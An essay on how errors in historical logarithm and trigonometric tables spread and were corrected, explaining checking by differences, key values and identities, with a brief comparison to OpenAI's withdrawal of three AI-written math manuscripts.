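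Even the published correction of the six errors contained a mistake. The Astronomical Society's report of Babbage's paper listed what it called the correct logarithms, so that owners could amend their tables, but for 24,626 it gave 3913940 instead of 3913939. Someone with Gardiner's table of 1742, which had the same wrong value, would have seen no need to change it, while someone with Taylor's table would have replaced the right value with the wrong one.

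### Corrections that did not arrive

Readers could use a correction only if they knew that it existed and that it applied to their copy. The *Opus Palatinum* of 1596, a large collection of trigonometrical tables, shows how they could lack this knowledge. According to Lardner, the last nine figures of its first cotangent were wrong. Because of how the table was calculated, the error carried into the following entries, shrinking slowly until it vanished on the eighty-sixth page. The mathematician Bartholomaeus Pitiscus recalculated all 86 pages, and the new pages replaced the old ones in unsold copies. Lardner dates this to 1607 and calls it thirteen years after the original, though his dates are eleven years apart. By then most copies had been sold, and these kept the errors.

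In 1778 Johann Schulze published a collection of tables in Berlin that reprinted all of the faulty part of the *Opus Palatinum*, 171 years after the correction. He had used the copy in the Berlin Academy's library, which still had the old pages, and nothing on the title page would have warned him. Lardner explains how to recognise a corrected copy. The first 86 pages are in worn type on poorer paper, so they look worse than the faulty pages they replaced, and the words *basis* and *hypothenusa* have changed places at the foot of page 7, which is a new mistake.

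Corrections to the nineteen errors in Taylor's tables had a better chance of reaching readers, because the *Nautical Almanac* for 1832 listed the errors and many users of such tables bought the almanac. But the list contained a misprint. One of the errors was in the cosine of 14°18′3″, and the list gave the angle as 4°18′3″. The almanac for 1833 corrected this to 14°18′2″, which was also wrong. In July 1834, Lardner wrote that the 1836 volume would need an "Erratum of the Erratum of the Errata", to argue that people could never keep errors out of such work.

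The episode was more funny than harmful. The original notice told readers to change 3398 to 3298. Entries in that part of the table fall by about five units for each second of arc, so the entry for 14°18′2″ must end in roughly 3303. A reader sent there by the second notice would have found no 3398 to change and might have checked the next line. When a correction quotes the wrong value as well as the right one, readers can tell if they are looking at the wrong entry.

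Published corrections did not always reach other people working with the tables. François Callet's table had an error in the logarithm of 102,467, and Babbage copied it. Reading the proofs against Hutton's table did not expose the mistake, probably because Hutton had it too. In 1845 William Galbraith reported the error in an Edinburgh journal, naming all three tables and remarking that such errors were not as well known as they should be. A Mr Boyden sent the same correction to the *Astronomical Journal* in 1854, and August Gernerth published it again in 1863, in a journal for Austrian grammar schools. Galbraith and Gernerth also both reported an error at 106,888. As Roegel transcribes the two notices, Galbraith's corrected value is itself wrong in the fourth decimal, while Gernerth's is right.

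These are probably the two serious errors that bibliographers found yet again in the twentieth century. History of Information is therefore wrong to say that no further errors came to light after the second edition.

Table-makers had two ways of doing better, and one was to make each correction permanent. When printers set new type for each edition, they introduced new errors. Charles Hutton wrote in the preface to his *Mathematical tables* that he undertook the work because the errors in the fifth edition of Sherwin's tables had multiplied "beyond all tolerable bounds". A stereotype plate, a solid metal cast of a whole page, prevented this because figures could not fall out of it and the next printing began from the corrected plate. Babbage expected that tables printed from such plates would "by the gradual extirpation of error, at last become perfect". His plates were used until 1889, and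 successive printings did remove errors. But Roegel notes that the list of constants at the back of the book was full of mistakes, most of which nobody ever corrected. Presumably few readers used the list, so few complained.

Callet's publisher also corrected stereotype plates. Babbage found all six errors in the 1795 impression and none in the later ones. The corrections reached people who bought a new copy, but they did not fix the books that others had already made from old copies. Two copies of Callet with different figures could also look much alike.

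The other way was to ask readers to report errors. The usual story about Vega is that he promised a gold ducat to anyone who found a mistake in his tables. Sang's similar offer is on record. In 1872 he was giving a copy of his new seven-place table to anyone who reported an error in it, and a Dr Whitcom of Milwaukee wrote to him about the logarithm of 52,943. Sang had calculated only the logarithms of numbers above 100,000 himself and had taken the rest, including this misprint, from older books. He confirmed the error independently by adding the logarithms of 11 and 4,813, whose product is 52,943, from his 28-place manuscript. He then traced the misprint back through eight other tables to Vlacq, which meant it had lasted 244 years.

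Much later, in 1943, the journal *Mathematical Tables and Other Aids to Computation* began printing regular pages of numbered errata, which gave people a place to send such reports. Entry 99, in *Mathematical Tables—Errata* (1947), concerns a German six-figure trigonometrical table of 1932 that an American publisher had reprinted in 1945. The entry names both editions, refers to two earlier lists of errors in the book, and adds two more from correspondents in Palestine, one of them the superintendent of surveys there. An owner of either edition who found this entry could follow it to the others. Galbraith, Boyden and Gernerth had nothing like that. Owners still had to read the journal and correct their books by hand.

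### A withdrawal within a day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that it had not released. They concerned 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that, according to the company's public change log, one sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two other papers depended.

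This follows the pattern of Vlacq's misprints on a small scale, with one slip at the source and further faults in works that relied on it, but the speed of the correction differed.

| Error | First published | Correction published | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Opus Palatinum*, first 86 pages | 1596 | 1607 | Schulze reprinted the old pages in 1778 |
| Vlacq's 57,628 and 57,629 | 1628 | 1794, by Vega | Hutton's edition of 1822 still had both wrong |
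| Vlacq's 52,943 | 1628 | 1872, by Sang | |
| Callet's 102,467 | 1795 or earlier | 1845, by Galbraith | two more people reported it, in 1854 and 1863 |
| OpenAI's sign error | 6 October 2026 | 7 October 2026 | OpenAI withdrew two dependent papers with the first |

OpenAI had advantages over the table-makers. It had published all three manuscripts and could tell which of them used the faulty construction. Nobody in 1794 had a list of the books that depended on Vlacq. Babbage had to reconstruct one from the errors, and he got as far as he did only because he owned a remarkable collection of tables. OpenAI also kept the manuscripts in one online repository, with a page for each and a dated record of changes, so anyone who returned to it would see the withdrawal. When Schulze returned to a library, the pages he found were still uncorrected.

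None of this made the error easier to find. The file name of one withdrawn manuscript, on a question in algebraic geometry, includes the date 18 September, so the paper seems to have existed for more than two weeks before OpenAI published it. The three withdrawals cover only faults that came to light in a day, so we can't infer from them how many of the 722 manuscripts have faults, just as Lardner could not infer from 3,700 acknowledged errata how many errors remained in his forty volumes. A computer-checked proof would not have contained such a slip, but finding one in a paper without such a proof depends on someone reading it closely.

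Outsiders also have difficulty looking for the same fault elsewhere. Lardner could see from a list of nineteen errors that Taylor's computers kept forgetting to carry, and anyone with the book could then search for more of these errors. Mathematicians can study OpenAI's proofs, but TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) points out that they cannot use the model that wrote them, and that the company released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. If the model is prone to sign errors in some kinds of argument, OpenAI can find the other cases much more easily than anyone else.

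The withdrawal also changed only the repository. OpenAI could remove two dependent papers because they were its own. But a mathematician who had downloaded the first paper on 6 October and begun to build on it had to check the repository again to learn of the withdrawal, much as an owner of Taylor's tables had to buy the next almanac to learn of corrections. Most answers from language models aren't kept in any repository, so a user who notices a mistake, as Whitcom did, has nowhere to post it for others who got the same answer.

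## How does differencing find an error without recomputing the table?

Whitcom noticed one wrong figure in a table of a hundred thousand entries, and Sang could confirm the error because he had calculated logarithms himself. Most readers had no calculations of their own to check against, but they could compare an entry with those around it. The logarithm of 52,943 lies almost exactly midway between those of 52,942 and 52,944, so a large enough mistake in it stands out even to someone who can't calculate a logarithm. Differencing is a routine for finding such mistakes that a clerk can apply to every entry in the book.

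### Fourth powers and the number 24

Lardner explained differencing in 1834 because Babbage's machine was to run the method in reverse. His example was a table of fourth powers. Subtracting each entry from the next gives the first differences, subtracting each of those from the next gives the second differences, and so on.

- fourth powers of 1 to 9: 1, 16, 81, 256, 625, 1296, 2401, 4096, 6561
- first differences: 15, 65, 175, 369, 671, 1105, 1695, 2465
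- second differences: 50, 110, 194, 302, 434, 590, 770
- third differences: 60, 84, 108, 132, 156, 180
- fourth differences: 24, 24, 24, 24, 24

The fourth differences of x⁴ are always 24 because each round of subtraction lowers the degree of the polynomial by one. The first difference, (x + 1)⁴ − x⁴, is 4x³ + 6x² + 4x + 1. The second is 12x² + 24x + 14, the third is 24x + 36, and the fourth is 24. Similarly, for any polynomial of degree n tabulated at equally spaced arguments, the n-th differences are all equal and all higher differences are zero.

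Someone can therefore check the table without knowing any fourth powers, by taking differences four times and seeing whether the final differences are all the same.

### What one wrong entry does

Now suppose the printer sets 2411 instead of 2401 for the fourth power of 7. Each entry is used in two first differences, so the difference before the mistake becomes 10 too large and the difference after it 10 too small. The errors in the second differences are +10, −20 and +10, and those in the third are +10, −30, +30 and −10. The table below shows each fourth difference on the same line as the middle of the five entries used to compute it.

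| Number | Printed entry | Fourth difference | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 24 | 0 |
| 5 | 625 | 34 | +10 |
| 6 | 1296 | −16 | −40 |
| 7 | 2411 | 84 | +60 |
| 8 | 4096 | −16 | −40 |
| 9 | 6561 | 34 | +10 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 24 | 0 |

The multipliers 1, −4, 6, −4, 1 are the binomial coefficients with alternating signs. In general, an error of size e in one entry disturbs p + 1 consecutive p-th differences, and it adds to them

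(−1)^r × C(p, r) × e, for r = 0, 1, …, p, where C(p, r) = p! / (r! (p − r)!).

The reader can locate the wrong entry from the pattern. When p is even, the largest disturbance is level with the wrong entry. When p is odd, there are two largest disturbances, equal and opposite, and the wrong entry lies midway between them.

Dividing the deviation at the centre by the middle coefficient then gives the size of the error. That coefficient is −2 for second differences, +6 for fourth, −20 for sixth and +70 for eighth. Here the peak is 84 instead of 24, an excess of 60, and 60 ÷ 6 = 10, so the entry is 10 too high. An entry that was too low would have produced a trough.

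The other disturbed differences are a check on the diagnosis. A single wrong entry disturbs five fourth differences in the proportions 1, −4, 6, −4, 1, so if the disturbances are not in those proportions, something else caused them.

### The logarithm of 19

A logarithm is not a polynomial, so its differences never become exactly constant. But over a short stretch a smooth curve is very nearly a polynomial, so if the arguments are close enough together, each round of subtraction gives smaller numbers. Table-makers had long relied on this, but Miller (1950) remarked in *Checking by Differences* that nobody seemed to have set out the details fully in print. The paper's main example is a five-place table of the logarithms of 10 to 30.

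At the start of that table the first difference is 4139 units in the last place, the second −360, the third +57 and the fourth −11. Around 19 the fourth differences are down to −3 or less in size, and only small irregularities remain. (If the arguments are too far apart, the differences may grow instead of shrinking, and the method fails.)

Miller then misprints the logarithm of 19 as 1.27857 instead of 1.27875, swapping the last two digits. A fifth difference uses six entries, so it falls between two lines of the table.

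| Position | Fifth difference, correct table | Fifth difference with the misprint | Pattern of an error of −18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| between 18 and 19 | 0 | −180 | −180 |
| between 19 and 20 | +2 | +182 | +180 |
| between 20 and 21 | +1 | −89 | −90 |
| between 21 and 22 | −4 | +14 | +18 |

A checker would see only the third column. The two largest numbers, −180 and +182, are on either side of 19, so the entry for 19 is wrong. The coefficients for fifth differences are 1, −5, 10, −10, 5, −1, and the three largest disturbances are close to −10, +10 and −5 times the same quantity. To reduce the effect of rounding, Miller adds the sizes of these disturbances and divides by the sum of the coefficients' sizes: (180 + 182 + 89) ÷ (10 + 10 + 5) = 451 ÷ 25 = 18.04. The entry is 18 units too low, and adding 18 units gives 1.27875.

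Repeating the calculation at a higher order checks whether the answer has settled. The seventh difference gives 633 ÷ 35, which again rounds to 18. Miller also considers leaving out the suspect entry and filling the gap with Lagrange's interpolation formula, the standard way of fitting a polynomial through known points. This is the same calculation, because using p neighbouring entries in the formula amounts to assuming that the p-th difference is zero and solving for the missing value.

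The estimate can be off by a unit or so because the neighbouring entries are rounded. A careful table-maker would therefore still recompute the logarithm of 19, but that is one entry instead of twenty-one. The correction of 18 is also a clue that two adjacent digits were swapped, since such a swap always changes a number by a multiple of nine.

### How much of the roughness is rounding?

In the table of fourth powers, any fourth difference other than 24 meant a mistake. The differences in a table of logarithms are slightly irregular everywhere, because every entry carries a rounding error of up to half a unit in the last digit, and differencing magnifies rounding errors as well as mistakes. Miller shows the effect with the quadratic 10x(x − 1), calculated at intervals of 0.1 and rounded to whole numbers. The exact second difference is always 0.2, but the second differences of the rounded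 values repeat the pattern 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, which averages 0.2.

Rounding affects a difference most when the errors alternate between +½ and −½, matching the alternating signs of the coefficients. The effects then add up to half the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. That sum is 2^p for order p, so rounding alone can change a p-th difference by at most 2^(p−1), which is 8 units for fourth differences and 128 for eighth. A larger irregularity proves that there is a mistake.

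A smaller one proves nothing either way, since the rounding errors around a blunder may happen to hide it. Take fourth differences and an entry that is wrong by e in total. The wrong entry contributes 6e to the peak. Its four neighbours, with coefficients 4, 4, 1 and 1, can reduce the peak by at most half of 10, which is 5. The blunder can therefore pass unnoticed only if 6e − 5 is no more than 8, which means that e is at most 13/6, or 2.17 units. The same reasoning for any even order p gives a largest hidden error of

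2^p / C(p, p/2) − ½.

| Order | Largest effect of rounding | Comrie's working limit | Error multiplied at its peak by | Largest isolated error that can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 2 | | 2 | 1.50 units |
| 4th | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2.17 |
| 6th | 32 | 22 | 20 | 2.70 |
| 8th | 128 | 80 | 70 | 3.16 |
| 10th | 512 | 300 | 252 | 3.56 |
| 12th | 2048 | 1100 | 924 | 3.93 |

The last column gets worse as the order rises. Higher differences magnify an error more, 70 times at the eighth order against 6 times at the fourth, but the largest effect of rounding doubles with every order, while the peak of a single error grows slightly more slowly. Typical rounding also grows faster than the error. A fourth difference of properly rounded entries usually strays from its true value by about 2.4 units, so a one-unit error, magnified to 6, is about two and a half times the usual rounding effect. An eighth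 difference usually strays by about 33 units, so the same error, magnified to 70, is only a little over twice the usual effect.

Differencing has to go beyond second differences when the function's own variation hides small mistakes. In the five-place table of 10 to 30, the second differences run from −360 to −52, and a mistake of three units would be hard to see among them. The best order to use is therefore the lowest at which the function's own differences are smaller than the roughness caused by rounding. Differencing further takes more subtraction and makes small mistakes harder to see.

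The working limits in the middle column come from the table-maker L. J. Comrie, who based them on many tables he had examined. The theoretical maximum is too high for daily use because rounding errors almost never combine to reach it. Comrie set his limits so that about one difference in a hundred would exceed them in a correct table, and anything larger was worth a closer look. Miller reports probabilities that support this. Rounding alone produces a fourth difference of 6 or more about 13 times in a thousand, and one of 7 or more less than once in a thousand. For sixth differences, 22 or more occurs about 8 times in a thousand.

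These limits explain why the forty last-figure errors in Vlacq lasted so long. Sang printed each true logarithm to fifteen places beside Vlacq's version, and the errors range from just over half a unit in the tenth place to 1.46 units. Even at the second order, where the method is most sensitive, rounding in the neighbouring entries can hide an isolated error of up to 1.5 units, so all forty could have escaped a perfectly careful check by differences. Such a check would have caught the misprint at 26,728, where Vlacq has 64646 for 64626. That is 20 units too high, and it makes the second difference about −46 when it should be about −6. Vega's book repeats the misprint, so nobody can have differenced that page carefully before it went to press.

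### Vlacq's 57,628 and 57,629

The two entries in which a loose 8 and a loose 4 apparently changed places are a good test of the method, because the same slip occurs at two levels of precision. The table below gives the last seven of Vlacq's ten decimals. The neighbouring entries, which Vega did not list as wrong, are shown at their exact rounded values.

| Number | Vlacq | Second difference | Correct | Second difference |
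|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57,626 | 6184749 | | 6184749 | |
| 57,627 | 6260113 | +398 | 6260113 | −2 |
| 57,628 | 6335875 | −1201 | 6335475 | −1 |
| 57,629 | 6410436 | +1199 | 6410836 | −1 |
| 57,630 | 6486196 | −402 | 6486196 | −2 |
| 57,631 | 6561554 | | 6561554 | |

The second difference of a common logarithm is very nearly −0.4343/x², which at this point in the table is −1.3 units in the tenth place. A second difference of −1201 is far larger in magnitude, so two rounds of subtraction are enough to reveal the error.

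Two neighbouring entries with errors a and b shift four consecutive second differences by a, b − 2a, a − 2b and b. The observed shifts are +400, −1200, +1200 and −400, and all four fit if a is +400 and b is −400. The first entry is therefore 400 too high and the second 400 too low, so the endings should be 35475 and 10836. A single wrong entry would instead shift three second differences by 1, −2 and 1 times its error. In Whitcom's misprint at 52,943, for example, Vlacq's entry is also 400 too high but its neighbours are right, and the second differences are about +400, −800 and +400.

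Recomputing the two entries confirms the result. Since 57,628 is 4 × 14,407 and 57,629 is 11 × 13 × 13 × 31, their logarithms are sums of others that Briggs had already calculated to fourteen places:

- log 57,628 = 0.6020599913 + 4.1585735562 = 4.7606335475
- log 57,629 = 1.0413926852 + 2 × 1.1139433523 + 1.4913616938 = 4.7606410836

The seven-place tables copied from Vlacq are a much harder case. From 57,626 to 57,631, the last three figures in the copies are 185, 260, 336, 410, 486 and 562. The steps between them are 75, 76, 74, 76 and 76, so the second differences are +1, −2, +2 and 0. These look harmless, and none exceeds the general limit of 2 for second differences.

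But the general limit allows for any smooth function, and we know much more about this one. The true step between neighbouring logarithms here is 75.36 units. Each entry can be out by at most half a unit, so a printed step can be out by at most one and must be 75 or 76. A step of 74 is impossible in a correctly rounded table. The second difference of +2 is also impossible, because the true second difference is slightly below zero and rounding can add at most 2. A −2 could occur by rounding only if three neighbouring logarithms all lay within about a thousandth of a unit of the halfway point.

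The fourth differences of the copies are −5, +7, −6 and +1. Because 7 is over Comrie's limit of 6, a checker who used his limits without thinking about steps would also have stopped here.

The seven-place figures alone are enough to find the fault but not to repair it completely. The two entries on either side, together with the known size of the steps, put the true ending for 57,629 between 410.78 and 411.14, so 410 should be 411. For 57,628 the range is 335.42 to 335.78, which could round to 335 or 336. The exact value is 335.475, so the copies' 336 is off by 0.525 of a unit, just over the 0.5 that rounding permits. Someone with only a seven-place table could correct the entry for 57,629 but would have to look up or calculate the one for 57,628.

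### Was the fault already visible on Vlacq's page?

Vlacq's readers may not have needed to do any subtraction. Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Reconstruction of de Decker-Vlacq's 1628 Table of Common Logarithms* shows that each line of the original had a number, its logarithm and a difference. If the difference column was right, a reader could add 75362 to the logarithm of 57,627 and get the correct value for 57,628, which differed from the printed one. The next difference should have been 75361, but subtracting Vlacq's two faulty entries gives 74561.

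The evidence that the difference column was right is indirect. The preface to Vega's *Thesaurus Logarithmorum Completus* (1794) lists about a hundred wrong logarithms in Vlacq and, separately, five wrong differences. The first list includes the logarithms of 57,628 and 57,629, but the second has no entry for either number. Vega missed other errors, so an omission is not conclusive, but it would be odd for him to correct these two logarithms and overlook a wrong difference beside them. The separate lists also suggest that he compared the two columns. The difference column was also right beside the two misprints that Sang found.

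We would also expect this if two pieces of type changed places during printing, because the difference column had already been set from the correct figures and would not have changed with them.

Vega also lists the misprint at 52,943, which Sang traced back to Vlacq in 1872. The correction had therefore been in print since 1794, and Vega probably did not copy the error. Babbage's readers compared that part of their proofs with Vega's book twice, so they probably overlooked the correct figure there. They could easily have done so, because Vega's ten decimals end in 85468 and the proof gave only seven, ending in 6. To catch the error, a reader had to notice that Vega's seventh decimal, a 5 followed by 468, does not round up to 6.

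Roegel (2012), in *Introduction to Chinese and Japanese tables of logarithms*, notes that the Chinese edition of Vlacq omits the column of differences. Its readers had the wrong logarithms without the printed differences that could have exposed the errors, although they could still have found the differences by subtracting adjacent entries themselves.

### What the check costs

A table of 100,000 entries has just under 100,000 first differences and about as many second differences. At ten seconds per subtraction, a clerk would need about 560 hours to compute them all, or fourteen 40-hour weeks. If the first differences are already printed, the clerk saves half that time, less the time needed to check that they match the entries. Each further order of differences adds about seven weeks.

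Recalculating the logarithms was a much larger task. Sang told the Royal Society of Edinburgh in 1874 that he had first thought of making a larger table fifty years earlier, and had more than once put the work aside "in alarm at its magnitude". The work began in earnest only around 1849, when he obtained Burckhardt's table of divisors, which lists factors of large numbers and so shows which logarithms to add to get another. By 1874 the results filled twenty-four quarto volumes and reached 320,000, about a third of the way to the intended million.

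Differencing also takes little work, because a clerk only has to subtract. The clerk does not need to know how the original computer found the logarithms, and the check uses a different procedure from most of the methods that produced them. Miller thought it almost always satisfactory for this reason, though he noted that it is meant for isolated blunders. A systematic error spread smoothly over many entries may leave the differences looking regular.

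Besides doing the subtractions, the checker has to investigate any suspicious differences. With Comrie's limits, a correct table of 100,000 entries would still produce about a thousand of them. Miller concedes that recalculating even one value in a hundred may be too much work for a printed table of a difficult function. The checker can then use the theoretical maximum as the limit, which gives no false alarms but supports a weaker conclusion. For instance, if no eighth difference exceeds 128, the table contains no isolated error of 3.2 units or more in the last figure.

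The table-maker can avoid this compromise. Calculations normally carry at least one more figure than will be printed. The table-maker can use these extra figures to see whether the rounding errors that actually occurred account for a suspicious difference, without recalculating anything. According to Miller, it is better still to difference the values before rounding them. The roughness is then confined to the extra figures, and a blunder large enough to matter in the printed table stands out. A reader with only the printed page can't do this, so the best time to run the check is before printing.

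## Which errors does differencing miss, and what did table-makers do about them?

Even a table-maker who differences every value before rounding will miss some errors. A wrong entry is the true value plus an error, so the difference between two wrong entries is the true difference plus the difference between their errors. If the errors follow a polynomial of degree lower than p, their p-th differences are all zero, so the table's p-th differences match those of a correct table. For example, if every entry is 500 units too high, the first differences are correct. If the errors run 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the second differences are correct, and if they run 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the third differences are correct.

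Errors that change slowly are almost as hard to detect. Suppose they follow a smooth wave that reaches 100 units either way and repeats every 100 entries. Each round of subtraction multiplies the height of a wave that repeats every L entries by 2 sin(180°/L), which is 0.063 here. The wave therefore changes the second differences by at most 0.4 of a unit and the fourth by less than 0.002, much less than rounding can.

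In *Checking by Differences*, Miller left two kinds of blunder for a later paper: equal mistakes in two successive entries, and a whole series of wrong values. Taylor's tables contain both.

### Six wrong entries in a row

In Taylor's table of sines, the forgotten carry at 25°5′4″ made that entry and the five after it 10 units too small. The logarithms here rise by about 45 units a second, so the first differences from 25°5′3″ to 25°5′10″ are about 35, 45, 45, 45, 45, 45 and 55. The second differences are −10 and +10 at the start, zero through the middle, and +10 and −10 at the end.

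Rounding can change a second difference by at most 2, so a checker would notice both ends of the run. Repairing it is harder. Correcting only the entry for 25°5′4″ moves the short step of 35 down a line. The differences also can't show which entries are wrong, because they would be the same if these six were right and all the others were 10 units too high. Someone has to recalculate at least one entry to find out.

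Taylor's computers could probably have caught this mistake. If they started from known values at every tenth second, as the list of errors suggests, adding 45 to the faulty value for 25°5′9″ would have given a next entry ending in 3443, where the known value ended in about 3453. Either nobody compared the two or nobody followed up on the mismatch.

### Adding up from a wrong start

Table-makers often made tables by running the method of differences backwards. Lardner shows how to rebuild the fourth powers by addition from five numbers: the first entry, 1, and the first difference of each order, which are 15, 50, 60 and 24. If someone writes 51 instead of 50, the table runs 1, 16, 82, 259, 631, 1306, 2416, 4117, 6589, but its fourth differences are still all 24. Differencing misses the error because the checker's subtractions undo the additions that made the table.

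In general, a mistake of size e in the starting difference of order k makes the entry n steps later wrong by C(n, k) × e. In this example the error is 36 at 10 and 4,851 at 100. The errors follow a polynomial of degree k, so differences of any higher order are still correct.

The remedy is to calculate a few entries, called key values, separately. Anyone who knows that the fourth power of 10 is 10,000 would see that 10,036 is wrong. Sheppard (1900), in *A Method for Extending the Accuracy of certain Mathematical Tables*, says that table-makers must check tables of this kind at intervals by direct calculation, because small errors accumulate.

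John Napier, who invented logarithms, could have used such a check. WordDisk's *Napier's second table* describes a list he made by starting from 10,000,000 and subtracting a hundred-thousandth of the current number fifty times. The last number should be 9995001.224804, but Napier's was wrong. Each subtraction started from the previous result, so a single slip would have affected every later number. Calculating the fiftieth power of 0.99999 directly tests the last number and takes only seven multiplications.

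Key values also allow a check by sums, because the first differences between two entries must add up to the gap between them. Sheppard extends a table of tangents from seven decimals to nine by calculating ten small steps between two values already known to nine places. The steps add up to 0.219143147, exactly the difference between the two known values, so Sheppard does not adjust them. This check would reveal an error in any one of the ten steps, but not two errors that cancel. Sheppard points out that a chain of additions can drift steadily away from the true curve and then steadily back before it reaches the next key value. If the drift starts or turns abruptly, differencing will catch it at those points, as in Taylor's run. If it does so gradually, the table-maker needs key values closer together.

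### The *Opus Palatinum*

The error at the start of the *Opus Palatinum*, which led Pitiscus to recalculate 86 pages, was not smooth. *A survey of the main fundamental European trigonometric tables* (Roegel, 2021) explains how it arose. Lardner wrote that the error diminished "gradually, though slowly", which wrongly suggests a smooth curve that differencing would miss.

Georg Joachim Rheticus began the tables and Valentinus Otho finished them. They had sines to fifteen places but calculated the cotangents and cosecants from the book's ten-place sines. A cosecant is 1 divided by a sine, so a sine that is too large by δ makes the cosecant too small by about δ × csc². At an angle of ten seconds the cosecant is more than 20,000, so its error is more than 400 million times the rounding error in the sine. The table below repeats the calculation for the first five angles. Its last column multiplies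 the five cosecants by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn. At such small angles the sine is almost exactly proportional to the angle, so all five products should be 20,626.481.

| Angle | Ten-place sine | Resulting error in the cosecant | Cosecant times 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10″ | 0.0000484814 | −0.01358 | 20,626.467 |
| 20″ | 0.0000969627 | +0.00384 | 20,626.488 |
| 30″ | 0.0001454441 | +0.00018 | 20,626.481 |
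| 40″ | 0.0001939255 | −0.00077 | 20,626.478 |
| 50″ | 0.0002424068 | +0.00065 | 20,626.484 |

The largest possible error shrinks steadily as the angle grows, but the actual error varies irregularly because rounding moved each sine up or down by a different amount. Differencing is good at finding such irregularities. It would have failed at the top of the table, where the second cosecant is half the first and the differences don't shrink, but it would have worked further down. At one degree, the sixth differences of the true cosecants are less than one unit in the tenth decimal place, and proper rounding can't push them past 32 units. In a column made by Rheticus's method, they would typically be in the tens of thousands.

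By the same reasoning, sixth differences would have exposed the fault from about the second page onwards. Third differences would have been much less useful, because for the first four degrees the true third differences are larger than the irregularities. Either nobody took the differences far enough or nobody acted on them. The calculation also gives some reason to doubt that the error disappeared on the eighty-sixth page, which is at about seven degrees. A rounded sine can still make the cosecant wrong there by more than 30 units in the tenth place, so the later pages either came from better sines or kept some small errors.

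A second formula would have exposed the error in the first entry within a few minutes. The cosecant of a very small angle is almost exactly 1 divided by the angle in radians, and ten seconds is 10π/648,000 radians. That gives 20,626.4806, where the book had 20,626.467. The calculation uses π but no sines, so an error in the sines could not affect it. Ludolph van Ceulen published π to twenty places in 1596, the year the *Opus Palatinum* came out.

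### Choosing an identity

Adriaan van Roomen, a mathematician from the Low Countries, was the first to notice the fault. According to Roegel (2011), in *A reconstruction of the tables of Pitiscus' Thesaurus mathematicus (1613)*, van Roomen used the identity

sec a + tan a = tan(a/2 + 45°).

The secant and tangent of 89°59′40″ must add up to the tangent of 89°59′50″. These three values equal the cosecant and cotangent of 20″ and the cotangent of 10″, so the test uses the faulty entries directly. In the table, the cosecant and cotangent of 20″ add up to 20,626.488, but the cotangent of 10″ is 20,626.467. The identity exposes the errors because it connects entries calculated from two different sines, whose rounding errors do not cancel.

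Checking that the sine times the cosecant equals 1 would have found no error in the *Opus Palatinum*, because Rheticus or Otho calculated the cosecant by dividing 1 by that same sine. The secants that Thomas Fincke published in 1583 have the same weakness. Roegel thinks that Fincke calculated them from the tangents with the formula sec² = tan² + 1, so they would have passed a test with that formula even where the tangents were wrong. Fincke's tangent of 89°59′ was correct only in its first four figures, and the error carried over into the secant.

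The best-known identity, sin² + cos² = 1, is also less sensitive to mistakes in the smaller of the two numbers, though it can catch a mistake in either, or in both if their effects do not cancel. At one degree the sine is only 0.017, so a mistake of 28 units in its seventh place changes the sum of the squares by about one unit. A table-maker who relied on this check would miss quite large errors in the sines of small angles, and errors of that kind did the damage in the *Opus Palatinum*.

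To protect the recalculation, Pitiscus worked out the sines up to 7° to twenty places, which left plenty of spare figures, and built his tables on a short list of key values, including the sines of 30°, 15°, 5° and 1°. Roegel also describes an arithmetical check in the *Thesaurus mathematicus* of 1613. Above each multiple of a key value, a row of digits gives the running total of the figures below it, with nines dropped. The last digit is the remainder when the multiple is divided by 9. For the chord of 30° the remainder is 6, so twice the chord must leave 3 and three times the chord must leave 0.

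This method, called casting out nines, catches most slips in multiplication and needs no second multiplication. It misses swapped digits, which change a number by a multiple of nine, so it would not catch Miller's misprint in the logarithm of 19. People forgot what the rows were for. Jean Bernoulli could not explain them in the 1780s, and Roegel's colleague Vincent Lefèvre worked out the rule only in 2010.

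### Tables with no smoothness

Differencing is no use for some tables, such as factor tables, which give the smallest number, other than 1, that divides each whole number exactly. Encyclopedia Britannica's *Mathematical Table* (1911) describes the main ones, which leave out multiples of 2, 3 and 5. In such a table the entry for 8,633 is 89, followed by 53 for 8,639, none for 8,641 and 8,647 (which are prime), 41 for 8,651 and 17 for 8,653. The entries vary so irregularly that a wrong one would not stand out.

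One division can confirm that a listed factor divides the number, but not that it is the smallest factor. If the table wrongly lists a number as prime, it gives no factor to test. To find these errors, a checker needs some other regularity. Multiples of 41 come every 41 numbers, and table-makers used such spacings to strike out multiples when constructing tables of primes. A checker could go through the multiples of 41, look for any marked as prime, then do the same for the next prime.

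Some printed factor tables were still very accurate. J. C. Burckhardt found 38 errors in Ladislaus Chernac's table of numbers up to 1,020,000. Nine were Chernac's own, and the other 29 came from type that slipped during printing. In 1893 J. P. Gram listed 141 errors in tables that covered the first nine million numbers. Excluding multiples of 2, 3 and 5, those tables had about 2.4 million entries, so one in 17,000 was wrong, roughly twice the rate in Taylor. D. N. Lehmer's new table of 1909 confirmed Gram's whole list. But accuracy depended heavily on the person doing the work. August Crelle's manuscript for the fourth, fifth and sixth millions contained so many errors that the Berlin Academy did not publish it, and James Glaisher later recalculated those three millions.

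### The Northampton table

The errors so far were in calculation or printing, but a table with neither kind of error can still be wrong about the world. Price made the Northampton life table from that town's records of deaths, and actuaries used it to work out what an annuity (a yearly income until death) was worth. *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables* lists the results. At 3 per cent interest, an income of £1 a year was worth £12.4360 at age 50 and £11.1500 at age 55.

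The differences of these values are quite smooth. From age 52 to 56 the second differences, in units of the fourth decimal, are −38, −39, −36, −36 and −37. At 50 the second difference is +45, which would make a checker stop and recalculate. The checker would find that the entry is correct and that the jump comes from the death rates, which rise more quickly around that age.

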